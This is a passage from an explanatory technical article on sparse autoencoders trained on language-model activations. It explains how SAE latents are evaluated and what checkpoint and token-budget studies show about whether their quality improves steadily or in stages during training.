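# How the quality of sparse autoencoder features changes during training

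## What a sparse autoencoder learns and how its latents are judged

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger network, usually a language model, to break those signals into parts that a person can understand. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a trained network from its inner workings and not only its outputs. An SAE has thousands or millions of units, called latents, and researchers hope that each one stands for a single concept, such as French text or comparative adjectives. Latents start with no particular meaning, and during training many acquire one that people recognise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used about 12 hours of a data-centre graphics processor on each of four SAEs, and much of that time is wasted if latents stop improving early in training.

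### From activations to latents

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that each layer modifies in turn. The numbers at a given layer are the token's activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that much SAE research uses, the list has 2,304 entries.

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a central motivation for SAEs. The usual explanation is superposition. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. If the model gives each concept its own direction, and only a few concepts are present on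 any one token, it can store many more concepts than it has dimensions, with slight interference between them. An activation vector is then a sum of a few concept directions, each multiplied by a strength, and no single entry of the vector belongs to one concept. Researchers call such a concept, or its direction, a feature.

An SAE is an attempt to undo that sum. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

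$$z_i = \text{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector and $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$. The vector $z$ of all latent values is much longer than $x$ (16,384 and 65,536 are common lengths for Gemma-2-2B). The more the input points along the encoder direction $e_i$, the higher the value of latent $i$. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and a latent fires when its value is above zero. The SAE adds each latent's decoder direction $d_i$ to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in proportion to the latent's value. The vector $b$ and the numbers $c_i$ are learned offsets.

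Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The reconstruction term is the squared distance between the input and its copy. The sparsity term is the sum of all latent values times a constant $\lambda$, so every firing latent adds to the loss. Without this term, the SAE could copy each input well by spreading it over thousands of latents, but the latents would explain nothing. The decoder directions must have a fixed length, since otherwise the SAE could shrink the penalty without changing the copy by halving its latent values and doubling the length of its decoder directions.

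One training step takes a batch of activation vectors, computes the loss, and moves all weights a small distance, set by the learning rate, in the direction that lowers the loss. The more than 200 SAEs trained for *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of eight evaluations, used batches of 2,048 vectors. Differentiating the loss gives the effect on a single latent in terms of $r = x - \hat{x}$, the part of the input that the reconstruction missed. On a token where the latent fires, the step pushes the decoder direction $d_i$ along $2 z_i r$, so $d_i$ turns towards the missing part, and turns further the more strongly the latent fired. The step also pushes the encoder direction $e_i$ along $(2\,d_i \cdot r - \lambda)(x - b)$. The latent becomes more sensitive to similar inputs if firing more strongly would reduce the reconstruction error by more than it would increase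 the penalty, and less sensitive otherwise.

Both pushes are zero on tokens where the latent does not fire, so a latent learns only from the tokens on which it fires. Latents therefore get very unequal amounts of training. After 5 million tokens, a latent that fires on one token in a hundred has fired 50,000 times, while one that fires on one token in a hundred thousand has fired 50 times. A latent that never fires stays dead unless the training recipe includes a way to revive it.

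### Five ways of keeping latents sparse

The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents that fire on a token. The design above, ReLU with an L1 penalty, controls L0 only indirectly through $\lambda$. Gao and colleagues point out that the penalty also shrinks every positive latent value towards zero. Their TopK SAE drops the penalty and fixes L0 at $k$ by keeping the $k$ largest latent values on each token and setting the rest to zero.

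A BatchTopK SAE applies the same rule to a whole batch of $B$ tokens, keeping the $k \cdot B$ largest values, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes any value below it. A Matryoshka SAE, usually built on BatchTopK, changes the loss by adding up the reconstruction errors of nested parts of the dictionary. Each part has to reconstruct the input using only its own latents. In Chanin's version, the parts are the first 2,048 latents, the first 8,192, and all 32,768.

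The choice of activation function matters when comparing an SAE's checkpoints during training. Karvonen and colleagues find that many evaluation scores correlate strongly with sparsity. In a ReLU SAE, L0 can change between checkpoints, so a score may rise because fewer latents fire per token, even if the latents still detect the same things. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs largely avoid this problem because $k$ stays fixed, apart from a possible adjustment at the very beginning of training.

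### The scores

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers can't check latents against them directly. They use substitute measures instead, which fall roughly into measures of the whole SAE and measures of single latents.

Reconstruction error is the average of $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$ over held-out tokens. Gao and colleagues divide it by the error from always predicting the mean activation, so 0 means perfect reconstruction and 1 means the autoencoder does no better than predicting the mean.

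Loss recovered asks whether the reconstruction preserves what the language model needs. The experimenter replaces $x$ by $\hat{x}$ inside the running model and measures how well the model still predicts the next token:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace the activations. If the three are 2.5, 2.7 and 12.5, the score is 0.98. Zeroing the activations raises the loss so much that even a mediocre reconstruction scores close to 1, so small differences near the top of the scale can correspond to large differences in how well the model predicts text. The largest SAE of Gao and colleagues, with 16 million latents, recovers 98.2% of the loss in GPT-4 by this formula, but GPT-4 with that reconstruction inserted predicts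 text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The autointerp (automated interpretability) score is computed for one latent at a time. A language model reads passages on which the latent fires, with the firing tokens highlighted, and writes a short description. A language model then uses the description to predict which passages in an unlabelled set make the latent fire. The score is the share of correct predictions. Karvonen and colleagues use a test set of 14 passages: two on which the latent fires most strongly, two more drawn with a preference for strong firing, and ten chosen at random.

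Gao and colleagues cite an example from earlier work of a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". If the describing model writes "the word stop", the judge might correctly pick the four firing passages but also pick a random passage about a bus stop. It would then get 13 of 14 right, or 0.93, even though the description is clearly too broad. Random passages seldom contain the near misses that would reveal this. A judge that picked no passages at all would still get ten of 14 right, or 0.71. Chanin measured 0.69 for an SAE with random weights and 0.79 for the trained SAE it imitated, so a good SAE can score only 0.1 higher than a meaningless one.

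Sparse probing tests how well a few latents capture a concept that people chose in advance. Given a dataset labelled for the concept, such as whether a biography is about a nurse, the experimenter finds the $k$ latents whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples, trains a simple classifier on those $k$ values alone, and reports its accuracy on new examples. With $k = 1$, the score measures whether a single latent carries the concept. Karvonen and colleagues use 35 such yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. Their baseline selects raw entries of the activation vector instead of latents and has an accuracy of 0.65.

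Some later comparisons measure a fault called feature absorption. An SAE may have a latent for "starts with S" that fires on nearly all such words but not on "short", because a more specific latent for "short" also represents its first letter. Sparsity pressure favors this because one latent fires instead of two, but it leaves the general latent with arbitrary exceptions. The absorption score is the share of a concept that these other latents represent in place of the main one.

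Autointerp and sparse probing both evaluate only the encoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE, which destroys its reconstructions, and neither score changed by more than noise. A latent can therefore have a good description of when it fires even if its decoder direction is wrong.

Decoder directions get their own test when there are two SAEs to compare. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. To ask how much of SAE A reappears in SAE B, one has to pair up their latents, because numbering is arbitrary and latent 17 in one has nothing to do with latent 17 in the other. Greedy matching gives each latent of A its most similar partner in B and allows several latents to share a partner. Hungarian matching, after the algorithm that computes it, demands one-to-one pairs and picks the pairing $P$ with the highest total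 similarity:

$$P = \arg\max_{P} \sum_{j} \cos\left(d^A_j,\, d^B_{P(j)}\right)$$

An example with two latents on each side shows the difference. Suppose $a_1$ has similarity 0.9 with $b_1$ and 0.3 with $b_2$, while $a_2$ has similarity 0.8 with $b_1$ and 0.4 with $b_2$. Greedy matching pairs both $a_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, for a mean of 0.85. Hungarian matching can use $b_1$ only once, so it pairs $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$, for a mean of 0.65. The greedy mean is higher because it ignores $b_2$, which no latent in A matches well.

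Ghosh and colleagues make the test stricter by running Hungarian matching separately on encoder and decoder directions. They count a latent as shared only if both matchings select the same partner and both similarities exceed 0.7. Agreement between the matchings is weak evidence on its own, because the best available partner may still have dissimilar encoder and decoder directions. Within a single training run, no matching is needed, because each latent keeps its index and its direction can be compared with its own direction earlier in training.

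### What "in stages" can mean

People who say that SAE latents improve in stages may have any of three claims in mind, and the claims need different data.

In the simplest case, a single score stays flat for a while, rises quickly, then stays flat again. Testing for this takes many closely spaced checkpoints, because a smooth climb measured at only two points looks the same as a jump. The six checkpoints of Karvonen and colleagues, at 0, 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 million tokens, can show where most of the gain falls but make it hard to distinguish a jump from a steep slope. Chanin saved 28 checkpoints per run. The jump must also exceed the noise in the score, which Chanin estimates at about 0.016 for a single comparison of autointerp scores, and it should recur in a run from another random start.

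A weaker claim is that different scores level off at different times. Even if every curve is smooth, reconstruction might be nearly finished improving while the autointerp score is still far from its final value. In announcing the beta version of *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported that the number of tokens before a plateau varied considerably between metrics. Testing this claim requires several scores on the same checkpoints and a rule for when a score counts as level, such as being within noise of its final value.

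Groups of latents may mature at different times, for example frequent latents early and rare ones late. This is plausible because a rare latent may need a hundred or a thousand times as many tokens as a frequent one to receive the same number of updates. An average over latents can't test this hypothesis. If ten thousand latents each went from meaningless to clear in one sudden step, each at a different time, the average score would still rise smoothly. Testing the hypothesis requires a score for each latent at each checkpoint, with latents grouped by how often they fire or by what they respond to.

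If features improved steadily rather than in stages, each score would rise by gradually smaller amounts from checkpoint to checkpoint, the scores would approach their final values at about the same time, and the whole distribution of latents would shift upward. Shrinking gains alone are not evidence of stages, because almost every quantity in machine learning improves quickly at first and slowly later.

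### Checkpoints and token budgets

An SAE trained on 150 million tokens can be either a checkpoint from a longer run or the final result of a separate run with a budget of 150 million tokens. The two differ, mainly because of the learning rate.

Karvonen and colleagues raise the learning rate from zero over the first 1,000 steps, hold it constant, and lower it to zero over the last 20% of a 500-million-token run. The decay begins at 400 million tokens, so their checkpoint at 150 million comes from the period when the rate was at its maximum. A separate 150-million-token run with the same schedule would begin its decay at 120 million tokens and end with a learning rate of zero. At a high rate, the weights keep moving around a good solution, and the decay lets them settle into it.

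The best evidence on the size of the effect of learning rate decay comes from language models. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 210 million parameters at a constant learning rate, then decayed the rate over the last 20% of steps. The loss fell sharply as soon as the decay began. The older cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually over the whole run, which makes the problem look milder, but a checkpoint from partway through is still worse than the result of a run planned to end there. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes this as path dependence, since the planned length of a run affects the rate at every step. Neither work trained SAEs. The mechanism is general enough that mid-run SAE checkpoints should also understate what the same number of tokens could achieve, but these results don't show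 by how much. A jump in quality during the last fifth of an SAE run is also weak evidence of a stage in learning, because the schedule alone could produce it.

Karvonen and colleagues also increase the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 5,000 steps. At 2,048 tokens per step, their checkpoint at 5 million tokens falls near step 2,400, when the penalty on a ReLU SAE has reached about half its final strength if the increase is linear. At that checkpoint, the SAE has therefore been trained on a different loss from the one used later in training.

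Ghosh and colleagues instead trained separate SAEs on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens. They report using the same number of optimisation steps for every budget, with decay after 80% of training. On that description, their SAEs differ in little but the amount of data, whereas two checkpoints of one run differ in data, number of steps and often learning rate. A curve of checkpoints shows how good the SAE would be if the run were stopped early at each point, while a curve of budgets shows how good it would be if training had been planned to end there.

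### Which latents get a score

Autointerp needs passages on which a latent fires, so it cannot score dead latents. Karvonen and colleagues therefore average over 1,000 latents drawn from the live ones. If latents die or revive between two checkpoints, the two averages describe different populations, which creates a selection effect.

Suppose an SAE has 600 live latents with a mean score of 0.85. By the next checkpoint, 200 dead latents have revived with a mean score of 0.70, while the original 600 are exactly as good as before. The mean falls to about 0.81, even though the SAE has gained 200 partly meaningful latents. If those 200 latents died again, the mean would rise back to 0.85. These numbers are invented, but the scale is realistic. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead, meaning they had not fired in 10 million tokens.

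This kind of mistake has also happened outside autointerp. Karvonen and colleagues originally concluded that ReLU SAEs suffered less from feature absorption than other designs. After they improved their training method, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption, and they now attribute the earlier result to a high share of dead latents.

Rare latents can also drop out of the average, even while they are alive. The autointerp test in SAEBench draws its passages from 2 million tokens of text. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would supply about two passages, and the test set alone requires four. A published average therefore favours latents that fire fairly often, which have also had the most training. Reporting the number of live latents alongside the average makes it much easier to interpret, and scoring a fixed list of latents, tracked by index throughout training, avoids most of the problem.

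### Studies of language-model training

Some studies use SAEs to examine how language models develop, and the phases they describe are easy to confuse with phases in the training of an SAE itself. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, present SAE-Track, which fits an SAE to each of a series of language model checkpoints and starts each SAE from the weights of the previous one. They describe three phases: an initial one with features for single tokens and much noise, an emergent one in which features for broader concepts form, and a convergent one in which both kinds stabilise. Other studies use crosscoders, relatives of the SAE that read activations from several versions of a model at once and describe them with a shared set of latents. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies them to pairs and triplets of checkpoints, and *Evolution of Concepts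 in Language Model Pre-Training* reports results consistent with two stages of learning, a statistical one and then one in which features form. All three studies follow the training of the language model, using SAEs or crosscoders that are fitted afresh or updated for the model versions being compared. Their phases describe how the language model comes to represent concepts, and an SAE trained on a finished, unchanging model could improve steadily or in stages regardless of them.

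## Benchmark scores at successive checkpoints of one training run

Chanin saved checkpoints of 16 SAEs during training and scored each checkpoint, mainly to find out which SAEBench scores are reliable. In the four longest runs, reconstruction, sparse probing and autointerp all kept improving, and Chanin describes no jump in any of them. But the autointerp score is noisy enough to hide small jumps, and the first checkpoint after the initial one comes about 2,400 steps into training, so the curves can't show how the scores changed before then.

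### Sixteen SAEs and their snapshots

All 16 SAEs have 32,768 latents and take the activations after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B as input. Four of them, a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE at each of $k = 50$ and $k = 100$, trained for 1.5 billion tokens. Each run took 366,210 steps of 4,096 tokens. The learning rate stayed at its maximum for the first 1.2 billion tokens and fell linearly over the last 300 million. Chanin saved 28 snapshots per run: one before training, one each at 10, 25, 50 and 100 million tokens, then one every 50 million up to one billion and every 100 million after that.

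The other twelve are Matryoshka SAEs with $k = 100$ that ran for 300 million tokens, with a snapshot every 30 million. At every step, the training code draws $n$ nested widths at random between 64 and 32,768, on a logarithmic scale, and the latents up to each width have to reconstruct the input on their own. Chanin compared $n = 1, 2, 3$ and $4$ and trained each variant from three random starts. The long runs have only one random start each, because repeating them would have cost too much.

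Scoring the snapshots took roughly 500 to 650 hours on an H100 GPU, compared with about 84 hours to train all 16 SAEs.

### Scores that edit the latents

Autointerp and sparse probing depend only on when latents fire. Three other SAEBench scores come from changing latent values and measuring the effect.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a classifier with a deliberate bias. The experimenter trains it to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so it learns to rely partly on gender. The experimenter then finds the $N$ latents that matter most for predicting gender, sets them to zero, and tests the biased classifier on biographies in which gender and profession vary independently. If a few latents hold gender and little else, removing them should make the classifier better at recognising professions:

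$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy before the removal, $A_{\text{abl}}$ the accuracy after it, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier that never had the bias. If the three are 0.65, 0.71 and 0.95, SCR is 0.06 divided by 0.30, or 0.2.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether several concepts have separate latents. The experimenter trains one classifier per profession, sets the $N$ latents most important to the dentist classifier to zero, and measures how much each classifier's accuracy drops. The result for dentists is the dentist classifier's drop minus the average drop of the others. If the dentist classifier falls from 0.95 to 0.80 and the others fall from 0.95 to 0.93, the result is 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.13. The benchmark averages these results over professions.

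RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) intervenes on the language model as it runs. For example, the experimenter copies selected latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris" and has the model complete sentences about Paris. If the SAE is good, the completions should place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The cause score measures how reliably the intended attribute changes, and the isolation score measures how well the other attributes stay the same. Karvonen and colleagues define the disentanglement score as the average of the two.

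Chanin also used sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that replaces the five original datasets with 113 yes-or-no tasks and tunes each classifier by cross-validation.

### Which scores rose and which fell

The table shows each score's trend over the four long runs. It also shows the score's standard deviation across Chanin's five evaluations of one unchanged SAE, and the smallest difference between two single evaluations that can be distinguished from this noise.

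| Score | Trend over 1.5 billion tokens | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k = 5$ | rises in all four runs | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | rises in all four runs | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Autointerp | rises in all four runs | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | rises in all four runs | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL cause | nearly flat | 0.019 | 0.075 |
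| TPP, $N = 10$ | rises in all four runs | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, $N = 50$ | falls in all four runs | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, $N = 500$ | falls in all four runs | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | falls in both BatchTopK runs | 0.008 | 0.031 |

Chanin says that scores for autointerp, both kinds of sparse probing and RAVEL disentanglement rise monotonically. For autointerp, this is best read as describing the overall trend, because the noise is large enough that some checkpoints will probably score lower than the ones just before them.

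RAVEL disentanglement rises while cause and isolation, the two scores it averages, stay nearly flat, possibly because the average is much less noisy. Across repeated evaluations, cause and isolation have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.001. Their errors must therefore almost cancel, so when an evaluation changes the intended attribute more often, it also disturbs the others more. A gain of 0.01 would be clear in the average but too small to distinguish from noise in either component.

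For TPP and SCR, Chanin fitted straight lines to the scores from 100 million tokens onwards. Whether TPP rises or falls during training depends on how many latents the experimenter removes. The four slopes are between +0.010 and +0.039 per billion tokens with 10 latents removed, and between −0.026 and −0.062 with 500. The sign changes between 20 and 50 latents. Karvonen and colleagues use 20 for their main results, and at that setting the slopes range from −0.017 to +0.014, so TPP hardly changes over 1.4 billion tokens of training.

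SCR with 10 latents falls by 0.065 per billion tokens in the BatchTopK SAE with $k = 50$ and by 0.033 in the one with $k = 100$. Over 1.4 billion tokens, the drops total about 0.09 and 0.05, both larger than the smallest reliable difference. In the Matryoshka SAE with $k = 50$, SCR with 10 latents barely changes (+0.005 per billion tokens). With 50 latents or more, SCR falls in the Matryoshka SAEs too.

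### Whether a falling score means a worse SAE

Chanin attributes the declines to faults in the metrics, on the view that a score that gets worse as the SAE trains must reflect something other than quality. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both TPP and SCR.

That argument assumes that training improves the SAE, which is reasonable in an audit of metrics but circular as evidence about training. If one discards every score that falls, the remaining scores will inevitably show improvement. The case against TPP and SCR therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on whether the scores rise or fall. Some comes from Chanin's tests on synthetic data with known features, where both scores track true quality poorly at some of their standard settings. TPP also rises or falls across the same snapshots depending on a setting of the test, which is hard to reconcile with a real decline.

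Better latents could lower TPP at large $N$. Suppose that early in training a few hundred latents each carry a little information about dentists, and that later ten latents carry nearly all of it. Removing those ten then hurts the dentist classifier more than removing ten did before, so TPP at $N = 10$ rises. Removing 500 also removes 490 latents that mostly represent other concepts, which hurts the other classifiers and lowers the score. Chanin doesn't test this explanation, but it fits the signs of the slopes.

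The SCR decline is harder to dismiss, because it already appears at 10 latents and mainly in the BatchTopK SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs do best on SCR, and that most other designs do worse as the SAE gets larger. They suspect that general concepts split into narrower latents in larger SAEs. Longer training could have a similar effect. If the latent for "female" gradually stopped firing on some cases, and latents for particular names or titles fired instead, removing ten latents would remove less of the gender signal, which would be a real loss in one respect.

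If gender had only spread over more latents, removing 100 of them should recover much of what was lost, but the BatchTopK slopes are even steeper at that setting (−0.083 and −0.103). Chanin left the absorption score out of the audit because it diagnoses one specific fault. This makes it hard to tell how much of the SCR decline is real, although analyzing the snapshots could answer that with fairly little work.

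### How large a change has to be

To measure the noise in each score, Chanin evaluated one fully trained SAE five times with different random seeds. The SAE has about 65,000 latents and comes from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. Because the SAE didn't change, any spread in the scores came from the evaluation itself, for instance from the choice of latents or variation in the judging model's outputs.

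If each score has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. With an exact value of $\sigma$, a difference above $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or $2.77\sigma$, would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Five evaluations give only an estimate $s$, so Chanin uses the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which replaces 1.96 with 2.78:

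$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

For autointerp, $s$ is 0.004 and the threshold is 0.016. These figures are rough because five evaluations are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The estimate is more credible because autointerp has a standard deviation of 0.003 or 0.004 on all four SAEs that Chanin tested this way, which come from three families of language models.

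Averaging $S$ evaluations per SAE lowers the threshold to $t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \cdot s\sqrt{2/S}$. For autointerp, this is about 0.009 with three evaluations and 0.006 with five. (Chanin quotes multiples of $s$ of 1.6 and 1.0, but the formula gives 2.3 and 1.5.) Scoring the same 1,000 latents every time, instead of a new random sample, cut the standard deviation from 0.004 to 0.002 on the large Gemma Scope SAE but made no difference on a smaller one from the same collection.

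Scores also vary between snapshots because the weights keep changing while the learning rate is high. Chanin measures this variation with a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the standard deviation of the four SAEs' average scores after the first 100 million tokens, and the noise is the scatter of each SAE's snapshot scores around a smooth curve through them. The ratio is 14.2 for reconstruction error, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, and 1.8 for autointerp.

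Chanin concludes that with a signal-to-noise ratio below 2, picking the better SAE from a single checkpoint is roughly a coin flip, which seems too pessimistic. If both the signal and the noise are normally distributed, a metric with a ratio of 1.8 ranks a random pair of SAEs correctly about five times in six. But two late snapshots of the same run are nearly identical and differ far less than a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE do, so an autointerp score is much less likely to rank the snapshots correctly.

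### The shape of the rise

Chanin published the autointerp curves only as plots, so we can't tell exactly how much of the gain came early. The best account comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who scored a TopK and a ReLU SAE with about 16,000 latents at six points up to 500 million tokens. They report that many scores reached most of their final level by 50 million tokens, a tenth of the run, and improved slowly after that. They also warn that a small numerical gain may correspond to a large qualitative one, and that longer training may be worthwhile, especially for SAEs with more latents.

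Chanin's long runs have only three snapshots between the start and 50 million tokens. The first is at 10 million tokens, and the first trained checkpoint of Karvonen and colleagues is at 5 million. Chanin's batches are twice as large, so both checkpoints fall at about step 2,440. Neither study can therefore show whether most latents acquired their meaning suddenly at step 1,000 or gradually over the first 2,000 steps.

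The narrow range of the autointerp score makes the problem worse. Chanin's random and trained SAEs differ by about 0.10. If an SAE gains that much during training, a threshold of 0.016 allows only about six distinguishable levels from start to finish.

After the first 100 million tokens, a gradual rise in scores can be too small to detect between two nearby snapshots but clear across many. Suppose autointerp rises by 0.02 between 100 million and 1.5 billion tokens. Snapshots 50 million tokens apart would then differ by about 0.0007 on average, less than a twentieth of the threshold. A straight line fitted to all 24 snapshots from that period would still easily reveal the rise. With a standard deviation of 0.004 per score, the fitted slope would have an error of only about 0.002 per billion tokens, against a true slope of 0.014. The long runs are therefore well suited to distinguishing slow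 improvement from a plateau, at least if movement of the weights adds little to the noise. Chanin describes autointerp as rising throughout, which is evidence against a plateau, though the paper gives fitted slopes only for TPP and SCR.

Jumps are harder to find. A rise of 0.01 between two snapshots would look like noise if only those two were compared. Comparing the average of the five snapshots before the rise with the average of the five after it would reveal it, since the threshold is then about 0.006. Chanin doesn't report such a test. The evidence against jumps later in training is that nobody has described one in these curves, which makes large jumps unlikely but leaves small ones possible.

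The learning rate falls over the last fifth of each run, which could raise scores by itself. In the long runs the fall begins at 1.2 billion tokens, and only the snapshots at 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 billion come after that point. The shorter runs have two such snapshots, at 270 and 300 million. Chanin doesn't compare scores before and after the fall begins, and the straight-line slopes for TPP and SCR cover both periods, so they mix the effect of more data with the effect of a lower learning rate. An autointerp gain of less than 0.016 between the snapshots at 1.2 and 1.5 billion would be too small to detect from one evaluation of each. Separating the two effects would require continuing a run from 1.2 billion tokens at the full learning rate and comparing the result with Chanin's final SAE.

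### What three random starts add

Chanin used the twelve shorter runs to compare the effect of training stage with that of chance. Dropping the first two snapshots left nine scores per run for each metric, or 108 across all runs. Chanin then split the variance in each metric's scores into three parts: differences between the four variants, between random starts of the same variant, and between snapshots of the same run. The table gives each part as a share of the total.

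| Score | Between snapshots | Between random starts | Between variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| sae-probes, $k = 1$ | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Autointerp | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| TPP, $N = 500$ | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The share between snapshots includes both real change during training and random noise. The noise is small for reconstruction error, so most of its 0.61 share is probably real improvement between 60 and 300 million tokens. For autointerp, real change and noise are hard to separate, and the 0.72 share could reflect steady improvement, noise around a nearly flat curve, or some of each.

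Sparse probing with a single latent stands out because, after the first 60 million tokens, an SAE's random start explained about three times as much of the variance in the score as training on the next 240 million tokens. This would be expected if single latents for the tested concepts form early and then change little while reconstruction keeps improving, which would support the idea that different scores level off at different times. But the shares are relative, and the large share for random starts may only mean that five datasets are too few. That share falls from 0.71 with the five datasets to 0.08 with the 113 tasks in sae-probes, another version of the same test, which suggests that the choice of datasets explains much of the effect.

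Chanin also simulated pure noise in the same layout, and the between-variants share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials and 0.10 in about two in a hundred. Only seven of the 34 scores had a share above 0.20, and autointerp wasn't among them. The metrics' rankings of the four variants were also almost independent, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four very different SAEs of the long runs. Two snapshots from late in one run probably differ even less than two Matryoshka variants do, so it means little if different scores rank them differently.

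These results all come from one layer of one language model. Every curve is also an average, so none of them can show whether frequent latents mature before rare ones. Anyone could test this by scoring a fixed list of latents at every snapshot, because Chanin released the SAEs from both sets of runs on Hugging Face as sae-snapshot-panels.

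## Autoencoders trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens

Ghosh and colleagues compared their SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Most benchmark scores differ little with the number of training tokens, but the individual latents differ much more. On Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens closely match a latent in the 500-million-token SAE, compared with 29% for one trained on 50 million.

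Ghosh and colleagues trained each SAE on a middle layer of one of three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M or Qwen3-8B). They used four designs (ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) with 16,384 or 65,536 latents, except on Qwen3-8B, where they used only the larger size. They trained the ReLU SAEs at six strengths of the sparsity penalty and the others at target L0s of 80 and 160. This gave 60 configurations, each trained once per token budget.

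The smaller training sets are random samples of 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations in each buffer, all drawn from the same stream of text. A 5-million-token SAE therefore learns from tokens spread across the whole stream. This is a more favourable test than training on the first 5 million tokens, because neighbouring tokens have related activations and carry less new information. Sampling reduces the total computation by less than it reduces the training set, since the language model still has to process all 500 million tokens.

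### How many steps the small runs took

Ghosh and colleagues contradict themselves in describing the training. They give a batch size of 2,048 and say that they held the number of optimisation steps fixed across budgets, which would mean about 244,000 steps for every SAE. They also say that training used each selected activation once, but 5 million activations fill only 2,441 batches of that size.

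The measured sparsity all but rules out the simplest explanation, that the small runs just stopped after 2,441 steps. They use the same 5,000-step warm-up of the sparsity penalty as Karvonen and colleagues, and the penalty rises linearly in the cited training library, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. A run that stopped after 2,441 steps would therefore end at about half of the full penalty. For the Gemma-2-2B ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents and a penalty of 0.06, that would be at most 0.03. The 500-million-token SAE with a penalty of 0.03 has an L0 of 271, whereas the SAE with a penalty of 0.06 has an L0 of 83 at 5 million tokens and 84 at 500 million, so its penalty almost certainly reached full strength in the small run.

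In all 12 ReLU configurations on Gemma-2-2B, the SAE trained on 5 million tokens recovers less of the loss than the one trained on 500 million. This suggests that the small runs did not keep drawing fresh activations until they had filled 244,000 batches. If they had, their training data would have been a random 1% of a stream a hundred times longer. Such a sample would be as good as the full stream, so these SAEs should have matched the reference in quality.

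That leaves two main possibilities: training repeated the 5 million activations about a hundred times, or the runs were short and had a shorter warm-up. The claim of a fixed step count makes repetition more likely, but the paper doesn't confirm it. If the activations were repeated, the token budgets differ only in the variety of the data. If the runs were short, the SAEs with the smallest budget also had a hundredth as many updates as those with the largest. Either way, the 5-million-token SAE finished its warm-up, unlike the ReLU checkpoint that Karvonen and colleagues took at 5 million tokens.

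Repeating activations during training would make these budgets differ much less in effect than their sizes suggest. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) measures how well repeated activations replace fresh ones, using 96 BatchTopK SAEs trained on Llama-3.1 8B. It fixes the total number of activations shown to the SAE and varies how many are unique. Its quality measure is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. With 1.28 billion activations shown in total, an SAE with about 16,000 latents reached within 0.005 of its best explained variance using 20 million unique activations. An SAE with about 128,000 latents did so using 160 million.

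They summarised the results in a formula for how many fresh activations a repeated set is worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

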